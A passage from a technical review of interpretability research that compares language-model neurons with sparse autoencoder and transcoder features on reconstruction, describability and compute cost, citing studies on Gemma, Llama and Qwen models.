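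where p and q are the probabilities that the original model and the replacement give to each next token. A KL of 0 means identical predictions. If the original gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the replacement gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the KL is about 0.51.

Pruned neurons did badly at first. In Gemma 3 4B, their FVU was above 1, which is worse than always outputting the average vector. Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that this is because Gemma 3 normalises each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. They fixed the problem by training a linear correction,

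ŷ = W y + b

where y is the pruned MLP's output and W is a square matrix that starts as the identity. With this correction, neurons had a lower KL than transcoders across the models tested, but still had a higher FVU in most cases.

With the correction, each neuron still adds a multiple of one fixed vector, now W × down_i, so the units are still the neurons. W is also small, with about 6.6 million numbers per layer for Gemma 3 4B, compared with about 1.3 billion for a transcoder with 262,000 features. But W has to be trained, whereas using neurons usually requires no training beyond the model's own.

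The neurons also had an advantage because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the correction partly to reduce KL, but evaluated the transcoders without a similar adjustment. The comparison shows that a few strong neurons contain enough information to preserve the model's predictions well, but transcoders might match them if they were also trained on KL.

More complicated corrections give better evidence that the two measures don't always improve together. Adding a direct linear path from the MLP's input, and then an extra term for each neuron, lowered FVU but not KL. So some of the detail that counts toward FVU makes little difference to what the model predicts.

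Transcoders were much better than neurons at representing specific phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each pair, they looked for the neuron and the transcoder feature in the first six layers that best distinguished texts containing the pair from texts containing only one of its words. They then checked whether the pair appeared in the text that activated each one most strongly. In Gemma 3 4B, it appeared for 75.6 per cent of the transcoder features and 0.0 per cent of the neurons.

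This check matters because neurons scored well on the separation test, with an average AUROC of 0.988 in the best case. But a neuron can separate "social security" from "social worker" without representing social security if it responds to something else that differs between the test texts. The same problem affects other detection tests, including a set of 113 tasks on which neurons matched or beat transcoders.

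The transcoder's advantage over neurons depends on how it was trained. For Qwen 3 4B, a standard TopK transcoder passed the check on only 2.6 per cent of pairs, compared with 0.6 per cent for neurons. A Matryoshka transcoder, which has to reconstruct the output using smaller parts of its dictionary as well as the whole, reached 21.7 per cent. The neurons of Gemma 4 26B-A4B did about as well as the Matryoshka transcoder, at 20.1 per cent. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router picks a few of many small MLPs for each token. Each layer has about 92,000 neurons in total, compared with 10,240 in Gemma 3 4B. With more neurons, the model may be able to dedicate some to specific phrases.

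Google's Gemma Scope transcoders also produced more complete attribution graphs than pruned neurons did at 10 to 100 active units per token. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this with the replacement score, which is higher when more of the influence on the output passes through known units instead of error nodes. Their own TopK transcoders didn't beat neurons on this score.

### Scoring neurons as if they were an SAE

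Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, had already treated an MLP as if it were a ready-made SAE, with the neurons' activations as feature activations and their output vectors as decoder directions. They ran it through SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. In one version they used all the neurons, and in another they kept only the ten strongest at each token. They also tested a model with random weights. These are their results for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

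| Test | SAE | Transcoder | All neurons | Ten strongest neurons | Neurons of untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.70 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Detecting a given concept | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Predicting activity from a description | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Removing an unwanted correlation from a classifier | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

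Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs and transcoders offer only a limited advantage over neurons. The scores are close on several tests, and neurons are almost as easy to describe as SAE features when only the strongest are kept. But the last column suggests that some of these tests don't distinguish good units from bad ones. An untrained model has learned no concepts, yet its neurons do almost as well at detection as the trained model's and have almost no absorption. SAEs are clearly ahead on the last test in the table, where the untrained model scores close to zero, although Ye and colleagues warn that these scores are unstable.

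One of the researchers also labelled 200 units from the same model, 50 from each of four sources, without knowing which source each came from. The researcher found a recognisable pattern in 27 transcoder features, 15 SAE features, 14 neurons, and 18 neurons from the version that kept only the ten strongest. Most of the transcoders' lead came from features for surface patterns such as a particular word. The four sources were almost equal on broader concepts, with 8 to 11 units each.

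Good scores for both neurons and transcoders could mean that they contain the same units, so Ye and colleagues compared the output directions of neurons and transcoder features. Only 3.2 per cent of the transcoder's features had a similarity above 0.9 to any neuron, while 66 per cent had a similarity below 0.3 to every neuron. This doesn't necessarily contradict Shabalin and Piotrowski, because the two studies measure different things. Ye and colleagues count each feature once, however rarely it fires, and use a much stricter threshold for a match than Shabalin and Piotrowski do. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that neuron features are usually a small part of the dictionary.

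### Artefacts or concepts spread over many neurons

Ye and colleagues offer two explanations for the features that match no neuron. The transcoder may have separated neurons with mixed meanings into simpler parts, or it may have learned features that the MLP doesn't use.

An easily described SAE feature is weak evidence of a concept in the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B while preventing them from learning properly. They either fixed the decoder directions at random values or let them move only slightly from where they started. These SAEs scored 0.87 for how well descriptions predicted their features' activity, compared with 0.90 for normal SAEs, and 0.73 on a test of editing facts, compared with 0.72. These results don't prove that normal SAE features are artefacts.

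The same researchers also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare. Four types of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. The SAEs mostly found the common directions, so in a real model, features for rare concepts could be the least trustworthy, even though a dictionary should add the most for those concepts.

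There is also evidence that some features do separate mixed neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". In layer 22, three relevant neurons fired. One responds to "red" but also to "transparent", another responds to colours in general, and the third responds to similar-sounding pieces of words, such as "ted". A transcoder had features that fired only on "red", and the decoder of one was close to a weighted sum of four neurons:

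0.68 × (red or transparent) + 0.38 × (colours) + 0.15 × ("rid", "rig" and "rip") + 0.09 × (the letter R)

This sum has a similarity of 0.85 to the decoder, compared with 0.73 for the first neuron alone. The combination makes sense because "red" is the meaning the first two neurons share. However, this is a single hand-picked example, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure to what extent the model uses such combinations as units.

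A feature that doesn't reappear in another run isn't necessarily an artefact, since two SAEs can describe the same space with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues showed this with artificial data in which a group of known concepts lay in a low-dimensional space. SAEs reliably found the space but not the individual concepts. If this also happens in transcoders, researchers would do better to study groups of unstable features together than to interpret each one separately.

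Superposition would also leave concepts without a matching neuron. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) deliberately produced superposition in *Sparse Transformer*. They first trained a small language model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer but only 8 allowed to be active at a time. Its neurons were much easier to interpret than those of an ordinary model with the same accuracy. They then trained a dense MLP to imitate one of these layers, and each dense neuron mixed together about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons.

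A transcoder recovered the sparse model's output vectors with an average similarity of 0.709, compared with 0.465 for an SAE. But this test used the sparse layer, where each concept already had its own neuron. It doesn't show that a transcoder could recover the concepts after the dense MLP had mixed them, which researchers need it to do in an ordinary model.

Ablations test more directly whether the model uses a feature. Sheridan Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the same part of the residual stream, of which 63 closely matched the output vectors of these neurons and 24 matched them less well. Removing the 63 lowered the model's accuracy from 94.3 to 75.2 per cent. Removing the 24 had no noticeable effect, so Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as probable artefacts of incomplete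 training. But removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6 per cent. The 24 therefore carry part of the signal for addition, which the model can do without only while the other 63 are intact. They may still be poor copies of the same neurons rather than separate concepts.

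## How well can the units be described in words?

Attribution can rank a model's units, but the ranking explains little until someone works out what each unit represents. Shabalin and Piotrowski think researchers moved to trained dictionaries largely because SAE and transcoder features scored better than neurons on automated tests of how well a short description fits a unit. In 2026, several teams revisited that comparison, some by changing the test and others by changing what the description is about.

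### Writing a description and testing it

To describe a unit automatically, researchers run the model on a large collection of texts and save the passages that activate the unit most strongly. A language model then describes what these passages have in common, such as "words for colours". Researchers test the description on other passages, because it can sound plausible and still be wrong.

In a detection test, a second language model, the judge, uses the description to predict which passages activate the unit. In a simulation test, the judge predicts the activation at every token, and the score is usually the correlation between the predicted and real values. Suppose a neuron's activations on "the red car stopped" are 0, 5, 1 and 0, and the judge predicts 0, 10, 0 and 0 from the description "words for colours". The correlation is 0.98, although the description doesn't explain the activation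 on "car". The largest values dominate a correlation, so a description can score well without explaining the weak activations.

The method is practical for whole models. Researchers have used it to describe all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and these descriptions scored slightly higher on an automated quality measure than descriptions written by people (0.61 compared with 0.55).

### The older results

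Early scores for neurons were very low. Cammarata, who started an OpenAI project that tested automated descriptions of neurons in 2023, reports that only about 1.7 per cent of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. In the same year, Bricken and colleagues had a person rate units from their one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median score was 12 for SAE features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the unit. In 2025, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues also found features more interpretable than neurons on automated tests, and related work found transcoder features more interpretable than SAE features.

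These studies mainly measured whether the texts that activate a unit have something in common. Bricken and colleagues' scale also covered whether the explanation fitted the tokens that the unit makes more likely. However, a good score on any of these tests is weak evidence that the model uses the unit in the way described. In Korznikov and colleagues' study, SAEs with random decoder directions had features that were almost as easy to describe as those of normal SAEs.

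How describable a gated neuron seems also depends on whether researchers count its positive and negative activations as one unit or two. Different texts cause the two, so a single description covering both makes the neuron look more muddled than either half. Cammarata, like Shabalin and Piotrowski, therefore treats the signs separately and calls each one a pole.

Weak activations also lower the scores. Ye and colleagues found that neurons scored nearly as well as SAE features only when they kept just the ten strongest neurons at each token.

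### Sorting passages

The sort test doesn't need a written description. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, ten passages that activate one unit and ten that activate another. The judge then decided which of the two units an extra passage activates, so guessing would be right half the time. They ran 500 trials for each type of unit and each way of choosing the passages, using layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B.

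When the ten passages were those with the highest activations, neurons did about as well as transcoder features. Shabalin and Piotrowski then sorted each unit's passages by activation, split them into ten equal groups and took one passage from each. With these passages, neurons did noticeably worse than features.

Part of this gap may come from how often the units fire. A transcoder feature that matches a neuron fires less often than the neuron, so even its weaker activations come from a narrower set of contexts. This makes the passages that activate it easier to recognise.

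The sort test is also quite lenient. A neuron that responds to both "red" and "transparent" has two meanings, but it is still easy to tell apart from one that responds to legal terms. The good result at high activations therefore shows that neurons are as recognisable as features, but not that each neuron stands for a single concept.

A second experiment looked for different meanings within one neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski picked 50 neurons at random from the layer and collected up to 4,096 strong activations for each. They divided each neuron's activations into 16 clusters by which other neurons were active at the same time. Given examples from two clusters of the same neuron, a judge matched a new passage to the right cluster 93 per cent of the time. So even a neuron's strong activations usually come in several recognisable kinds.

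In a harder version, the judge saw only passages that activated the four other neurons most closely associated with each cluster, not passages from the clusters. It was still right 76 per cent of the time. This suggests that the neurons active alongside a polysemantic neuron carry information about which of its meanings applies. Later layers could also use this information, although the experiment doesn't test whether they do.

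Polysemantic neurons respond to several distinct concepts, but the standard procedure writes only one description for each neuron. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue that methods that write a description in a single pass struggle with such neurons. They instead split a neuron's activations into clusters before explaining them. Clusters that are easy to tell apart can still be closely related, so a neuron may have fewer unrelated meanings than clusters.

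It can be hard to count a neuron's meanings. The neuron for "red" and "transparent" also activates strongly on "visible", "display", "appear" and "redirect". Several of these words are about seeing, while "redirect" seems to be there because it starts with "red". The neuron has six meanings if we count each word separately, or two if we group related words.

### How many jobs does a neuron have?

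In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata generously estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

Cammarata acknowledges that these numbers depend on where one draws the line, most importantly on how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, and more weakly to stories about other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Another responds to Donald Trump, and more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected to him. Cammarata examined a few small samples more closely, counting only strong activations, and found that about 97 per cent of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. Not being an arbitrary mixture is a looser standard than having one job, so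 we can't read this figure as an improvement on the 90 per cent.

The estimate also depends on the layer and on how concepts are counted. For example, similar idioms in two languages could count as one concept or two. The tools can also make a neuron look less coherent than it is. Some of the Titanic neuron's activations seemed unrelated but turned out to come just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it checked only the preceding text.

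Cammarata explains most of the remaining polysemanticity as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first responds to one thing and gradually comes to respond to related cases. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combines unrelated things.

If superposition combines concepts in a neuron just because they rarely occur together, knowing one of the neuron's meanings gives no clue to the others. But if the neuron gained its meanings in small steps, they should form a chain that researchers can follow. Such a chain can connect almost any two concepts, however, so it's easy to find one once the meanings are known. In a more convincing test, judges would try to link the meanings of real neurons and of random mixtures without knowing which were which.

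The essay's most striking evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image model in which researchers found many of the classic polysemantic neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. When Cammarata changed the architecture but kept the size and training data the same, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. A shortage of neurons therefore can't be what made the original layer hard to interpret, but it could still cause polysemanticity in language models, which have to handle a much wider range of concepts.

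### What a neuron adds to the output

All of these descriptions start from what activates a neuron. Researchers can also describe a neuron by what its output vector does.

Tools called lenses translate vectors in the residual stream into tokens. The simplest, the logit lens, takes the dot product of a neuron's output vector with the vector that the model's last matrix uses for each token:

effect on the logit of token t ≈ activation × (down_i · output direction of t)

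This ignores the final rescaling step and any changes that later layers make.

The tokens a neuron makes more likely are sometimes much easier to understand than the passages that activate it most strongly. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe a neuron in layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B whose top passages include a notice about logging in as a member to view a page and a remark about "good news/bad news". It's hard to guess what these passages have in common, but the neuron makes forms of "sorry" and "apologies" more likely. Another neuron, in layer 41, both fires on "apologies" and "apology" and makes those words more likely.

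Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, judge whether a neuron is polysemantic mainly by its output. They interpret output vectors with a tool called the J-lens, which serves the same purpose as the logit lens. For example, neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires on a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. These subjects are almost unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. The existing automated description, based on what activates the neuron, doesn't mention John.

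Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed to two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still contribute to one concept in one text and to an unrelated concept in another, so this result doesn't show that 99 per cent of neurons have only one meaning.

The "John" example also shows that how well a unit can be described depends on what we count as a concept. A hacking tool and an evangelist are different concepts, but the model has to produce the same word for both. One description of this neuron is enough to explain why the model produced "John", but the neuron is a poor candidate for where the model represents the evangelist, because it doesn't distinguish him from the hacking tool.

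Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still treat neurons as polysemantic even in their effects. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* starts from the view that each neuron's activation contributes to several features of the computation, in ways that depend on the context. Their experiments use a one-layer transformer, so they don't directly contradict a result from a much larger model. Different definitions of a feature may also explain some of the disagreement, since a trained dictionary can split what looks like one concept at the output into many features.

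Shone and Dunlap also tested whether the meaning of an output vector changes from layer to layer. Earlier studies had suggested that models represent the same concept differently at different depths, in which case a description of a neuron in layer 10 would be little help in describing a neuron in layer 20 with a similar vector. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If so, researchers can compare neurons in different layers by their output vectors and group those that contribute the same concept. Ameisen and colleagues had trained cross-layer transcoders partly to deal with this repetition of concepts across layers.

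Descriptions of outputs have an advantage for weak activations, because they still apply when a neuron adds only a little of its output vector. But researchers need to know whether the activation is positive or negative in practice. For example, the "John" neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so the neuron promotes "John" by subtracting its output vector.

But an output description leaves out the conditions under which the neuron acts, so it would be useless for predicting whether the "John" neuron will fire on a new prompt. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, cover both the conditions and the output by calling a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". They select neurons for practical tasks using both the texts that activate them and what the J-lens shows.

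### What a neuron does in a circuit

A third kind of description concerns the neuron's connections. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. It traces which earlier neurons cause a neuron to fire and which later neurons use its output, then groups the resulting small circuits into "modes". Two texts about different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same thing in both.

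Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have either a single mode or one that accounts for the vast majority of their causal effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but found that even these have only a few modes that matter.

Grouping meanings by what the model does with them avoids some of the arguments about whether two meanings are related, but researchers still have to decide how similar two circuits must be to count as one mode. The result also weights modes by their effect, so a neuron can have a rare, unrelated meaning and still count as having one dominant mode. That is reasonable for explaining typical behaviour but could hide a meaning that matters only in unusual situations.

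Tigges and colleagues wrote the descriptions using AI agents that run experiments on each neuron instead of only reading its top passages. They then tested the descriptions in three ways.

Using a description of a neuron, a judge could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether it would fire in a passage, when the passages where it didn't fire were random text. Random text makes this test easier, because it is usually about something completely different. A vague description such as "places in the western United States" would do well for a neuron that responds only to Colorado. Passages about Utah would make the test harder, because they fit the description but the neuron wouldn't fire.

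Accuracy on a test like this is also a poor guide to how reliable the predictions would be on ordinary text, where most neurons rarely fire strongly. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on 100 passages out of 100,000, and the judge correctly classifies 95 per cent of those passages and 95 per cent of the rest. The judge would pick out 95 of the 100 passages but also 4,995 others, so fewer than 2 per cent of the passages it picked would strongly activate the neuron.

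The simulation test is more demanding because it measures whether the judge's predicted activations are good enough for the model to use. Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron, which raised the model's loss, and then replaced its activations with those the judge had predicted from its description. The simulated activations undid 73 per cent of the damage that the test could undo. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and the test could undo at most 0.008 of that, the simulation would undo about 0.006. The result applies only where the neuron is highly active.

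In the last test, the judge used each description to write new text meant to activate the neuron. These texts activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A vague description probably wouldn't be enough to write such texts, so the test is good evidence that the descriptions capture what drives the strongest activations. It is much weaker evidence about moderate activations, because the texts were written to push activation as high as possible.

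These three results show that researchers can describe neurons well enough to make useful predictions, but not that neurons are easier to describe than features.

### Weak activations and unusual texts

Tigges and colleagues defend their focus on strong activations by showing that most of a neuron's effect on later layers comes from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. They also found that stronger activations are easier to describe. If these findings hold generally, the neurons' poor results in the sort test over the whole range of activations matter less, because many of the confusing passages produce activations that have little effect on the model.

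Gemma 3 models are dense, meaning that they use all their neurons for every token. inneratom-ai (2026) found in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that these models have to keep between 21.5 and 37.9 per cent of their neurons at each token to stay within the same increase in loss. Descriptions that cover only the strongest few per cent of activations may therefore miss more of the computation in Gemma 3 than in the model that Tigges and colleagues studied.

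Average loss can also hide weak activations that are crucial for one answer. If a weakly firing neuron has a high attribution score, a description based on the passages where it fires most strongly may be wrong for the prompt that researchers want to explain. This could be why the description of one of Arora and colleagues' "Dallas" neurons is mainly about Houston.

The choice of texts also limits these descriptions. Shone and Dunlap cite evidence that descriptions of the same neuron change when researchers use a different dataset. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to both Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one reason researchers wanted to understand models was to anticipate unexpected behaviour in situations outside the training data. A description that works on ordinary web text may fail in those situations, because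 the passages used to write and test it contain few examples of them.

### Describing groups of units

Even if every neuron were described perfectly, a researcher would still have to read hundreds of labels to understand a circuit. Arora and colleagues, who had grouped the Dallas neurons by hand, later built ADAG (2026), a system that groups and describes the units of an attribution graph automatically. This makes it practical to study many more circuits and reduces the temptation to keep only the neurons with the clearest descriptions.

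An automatic label still needs a causal test. The researchers gave the ineffective "state" group in the Dallas circuit a sensible but misleading name, and a language model could have done the same.

Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that transcoder circuits may be more compact because one feature can replace several neurons that work together. Researchers could get a similar benefit without training a dictionary by treating a group of neurons as a single unit, although they might have to form new groups for each circuit.

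## What does each approach cost, and how does the cost grow with model size?

Studying a language model's neurons doesn't require training an SAE first, but training is only part of the work. With either approach, researchers also have to describe the units, run attribution for each question, and repeat some of the work when they switch to another model.

| Cost | Neurons | SAE or transcoder features |
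|---|---|---|
| Building the basis | none | a training run for each dictionary, unless someone has published one |
| Describing the units | once per model | once per dictionary |
| Answering a question | at least one forward and one backward pass | the same, plus running the dictionaries |
| Switching models | new descriptions | new descriptions, and usually new dictionaries |

### Training the dictionaries

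*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, gives some of the most detailed published figures. It describes more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, or over 2,000 counting versions with different levels of sparsity. They cover the attention output, MLP output and residual stream in every layer of the 2B and 9B models, and a few layers of the 27B model. Training the SAEs took more than 6 × 10²² arithmetic operations, over 20 per cent of the compute used to train GPT-3.

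The project also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations on disk. Each activation vector in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers of four bytes each, so storing 8 billion vectors from just one place in one layer takes about 100 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than running the model once more to regenerate them.

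A single SAE takes much less compute. One with 131,000 features could process a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, so 8 billion tokens would take about a day. The total compute is high mainly because a circuit can run through every layer of the model, which means many SAEs are needed.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the project to all five sizes of Gemma 3 and added transcoders for every layer. According to Google DeepMind (2025), this involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over 1 trillion parameters. The five models together have only about 44 billion parameters, or 88 billion counting the chat versions separately.

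Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) are more expensive still, because each feature has a separate output vector for its own layer and every later one. With L layers, F features per layer and a residual stream of d dimensions, the number of parameters is roughly

F × d × L + F × d × L(L + 1)/2

where the first term counts the encoders and the second the decoders. For a model with 32 layers, 4,096 dimensions and 32,768 features per layer, this gives 75 billion parameters. Ordinary transcoders of the same width would have 8.6 billion. Doubling the number of layers doubles the cost of ordinary transcoders but almost quadruples the size of a CLT.

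McDougall and colleagues reduced the computation by using code that skips inactive features and by starting their multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer ones they had already trained. They still trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) only for their two smallest models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 30 million features on a much more capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They acknowledge that CLTs can require a lot of computation up front, but think the simpler circuits justify it.

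### A worked example with Llama 3.1 8B

Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, which researchers can use as soon as they download the model. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs for the same model in *Llama Scope*. Their smaller SAEs each have 32,768 features, eight times the number of dimensions in the residual stream. The encoder and decoder each need a matrix of 4,096 × 32,768 numbers, so one SAE has about 268 million parameters.

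Covering the three places that Arora and colleagues tested (the attention output, MLP output and residual stream) in all 32 layers takes 96 SAEs. Together they have about 26 billion parameters, over three times as many as the model. The full Llama Scope release also includes transcoders and a second set of dictionaries four times as wide, for a total of about 172 billion parameters.

To estimate the cost of training the 96 SAEs, we need some assumptions:

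- Training takes 6 operations per parameter for each token, and running a network forward takes 2. These are standard rules of thumb.
- One run of Llama supplies the activations for all 96 SAEs, and each SAE trains only once.
- Attribution with RelP takes 6 operations per parameter for each token. This is probably too high, because RelP doesn't need gradients for the weights.
- A typical question has 100 tokens.

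For each training token, the SAEs take 6 × 26 billion operations and Llama takes 2 × 8 billion, for a total of about 171 billion. One question takes 6 × 8 billion × 100 operations, or 4.8 trillion.

The amount of training text varies widely. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained each of their SAEs in *SAEBench* on 500 million tokens. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 billion tokens for their narrowest SAEs, 16 billion for those with a million features, and 8 billion for the rest, including those of the width in this example.

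| Training tokens | Operations to train 96 SAEs | Questions RelP could answer for the same cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 8.5 × 10¹⁸ | 1.8 million |
| 500 million | 8.5 × 10¹⁹ | 18 million |
| 8 billion | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 280 million |

The first row is a plausible budget for quick experiments. Karvonen and colleagues tested SAEs with 16,000 features at several stages of training and found that many quality scores were close to their final level after 50 million tokens. But they warn that small improvements in a score can reflect important improvements in the features, and that wider SAEs may need more training.

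The last column counts questions where the researcher only wants a ranking of the neurons. Tracing the connections between neurons takes far more compute, because each target neuron needs its own backward pass. A graph of 1,000 neurons can take up to 1,000 passes. At that maximum, training the SAEs on 500 million tokens would take as much compute as tracing about 18,000 graphs, which is still more graphs than most research projects need.

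Features need attribution too, so these numbers don't mark a break-even point after which the SAEs save money. Running all 96 SAEs alongside Llama raises the number of parameters involved from 8 billion to 34 billion. A question could therefore take up to four times as much computation as with neurons, though code that skips inactive features would reduce this. The SAEs would also take up about 52 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, a precision that Lieberum and colleagues found makes almost no difference to the results.

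So however many questions researchers ask, SAEs don't save enough computing time to make up for their training. To be worth training, they have to give better answers, or answers that take people less time to understand. A few hours of a researcher's time can easily cost more than thousands of attribution runs, so an SAE that made circuits much easier to read could be worth training even at these prices.

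The compute needed to train the SAEs also looks small to a company that builds its own models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 7 × 10²³ operations. Training the 96 SAEs on 8 billion tokens would add about 0.2 per cent to that.

### Downloading an SAE instead

Many researchers use a published SAE instead of training their own. The download page for *gemma scope 2 4b it* has a few lines of code for loading one, and recommends a width of 64,000 or 256,000 features for most purposes. For a researcher studying that model, building the basis costs almost nothing with either approach.

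Researchers can reuse published sparse autoencoders only for models that someone has already chosen to cover. Neuronpedia reported in 2025 that the open-source Circuit Tracer library supported Gemma 2 2B and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and had since added Qwen3 4B. Collections such as Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen Scope have since extended the choice. Neuron attribution needs no such collection, so researchers can use it on a new open model on the day of its release, once they have adapted the rules for its architecture.

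Published SAEs can also come with incomplete instructions. Qwen Scope's developers filtered out unusually large activation vectors but didn't say where they set the limit. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore had to test these SAEs with limits of 5, 10 and 20 times the median size. A user who doesn't notice the filter could run the SAE on vectors it was never trained to reconstruct.

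### Describing the units

Karvonen and colleagues needed about nine minutes to describe 1,000 features and score the descriptions, using GPT-4o mini as the language model and a single consumer graphics card. If we assume the same rate for every unit, the times for Llama 3.1 8B are:

| Units | Number | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the Dallas circuit | 257 | 2 minutes |
| Features of one SAE | 32,768 | 5 hours |
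| All neurons | 458,752 | 3 days |
| All neurons, with each sign separate | 917,504 | 6 days |
| Features of all 96 SAEs | 3.1 million | 20 days |

Sending more requests at once would shorten all of these times, so the ratios are more informative than the times. Describing the features of all 96 SAEs takes about seven times as long as describing the neurons, or a little over three times as long if the two signs of each neuron get separate descriptions. Researchers can avoid most of this work by describing only the units that appear in their circuits.

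Finding passages that activate each unit also takes compute, and the amount depends on how much text researchers search. Karvonen and colleagues used 2 million tokens. A unit that fires on one token in a million would fire only about twice in that much text, leaving almost no examples from which to describe it. Tigges and colleagues compared their neurons' activations with those in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Running Llama 3.1 8B on that much text would take about 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations, nearly twice as many as training all 96 SAEs on 500 million tokens.

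Neurons therefore need no extra training, but interpreting them takes compute. A thorough search for what activates them can take more compute than training a modest set of SAEs, although the SAE features would need a similar search. One run of the model can cover all its neurons, and anyone can reuse the results. Tigges and colleagues' method, in which AI agents run experiments on each neuron, must take considerably more compute per neuron than writing a single description from the passages that activate it most.

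Neurons take more work to describe in mixture-of-experts models because there are so many of them. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, for example, has nine times as many per layer as Gemma 3 4B. The size of an SAE depends on the width of the residual stream and the number of features researchers choose, so adding experts doesn't automatically make it larger.

### Reusing SAEs on other versions of a model

An SAE trained on Llama won't work on an unrelated model such as Qwen, because directions in the two models' residual streams don't correspond. It may still work on a finetuned or compressed version of Llama.

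There is fairly encouraging evidence that SAEs trained on a base model also work on its finetuned versions. Lieberum and colleagues generated 1,024 responses with the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, then replaced its residual stream activations with reconstructions from SAEs trained on the base model. The model's loss rose only slightly more than it did with SAEs trained on the chat version. Zhengfu He and colleagues tested 64 of their residual stream SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 4,000 real chat histories, and found no significant deterioration except in the last layer.

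Reconstructions from one of He and colleagues' SAEs for layer 15 raised the loss by 0.162 in the base model but only by 0.090 in the chat model. He and colleagues don't conclude that the SAE suits the chat model better, since predicting chat text may be less sensitive to errors in the activations.

An SAE can miss concepts without much effect on the loss. Lieberum and colleagues measured how accurately the base model's SAEs reconstructed the chat model's activations, and the results were worse than the loss suggested. They suspect that finetuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing concepts, but also adds some new ones that have little effect on the next token. The base model's SAEs would have no features for these new concepts. That is a serious weakness for studying what finetuning changed, because the new concepts may be the ones that matter.

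When a model has been finetuned, finetuning the base model's SAEs too is a reasonable compromise. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues trained the base model's SAEs further on responses from the chat model. This gave a good result sooner than training from scratch and made the two models' features easier to compare.

SAEs can also work on longer texts than those they were trained on. He et al. trained theirs on passages of 1,024 tokens and tested them on documents of 8,192. In the last 1,024 tokens of these documents, the reconstruction error was 12 per cent higher than on the training data, and the average number of active features rose from 50 to 55.

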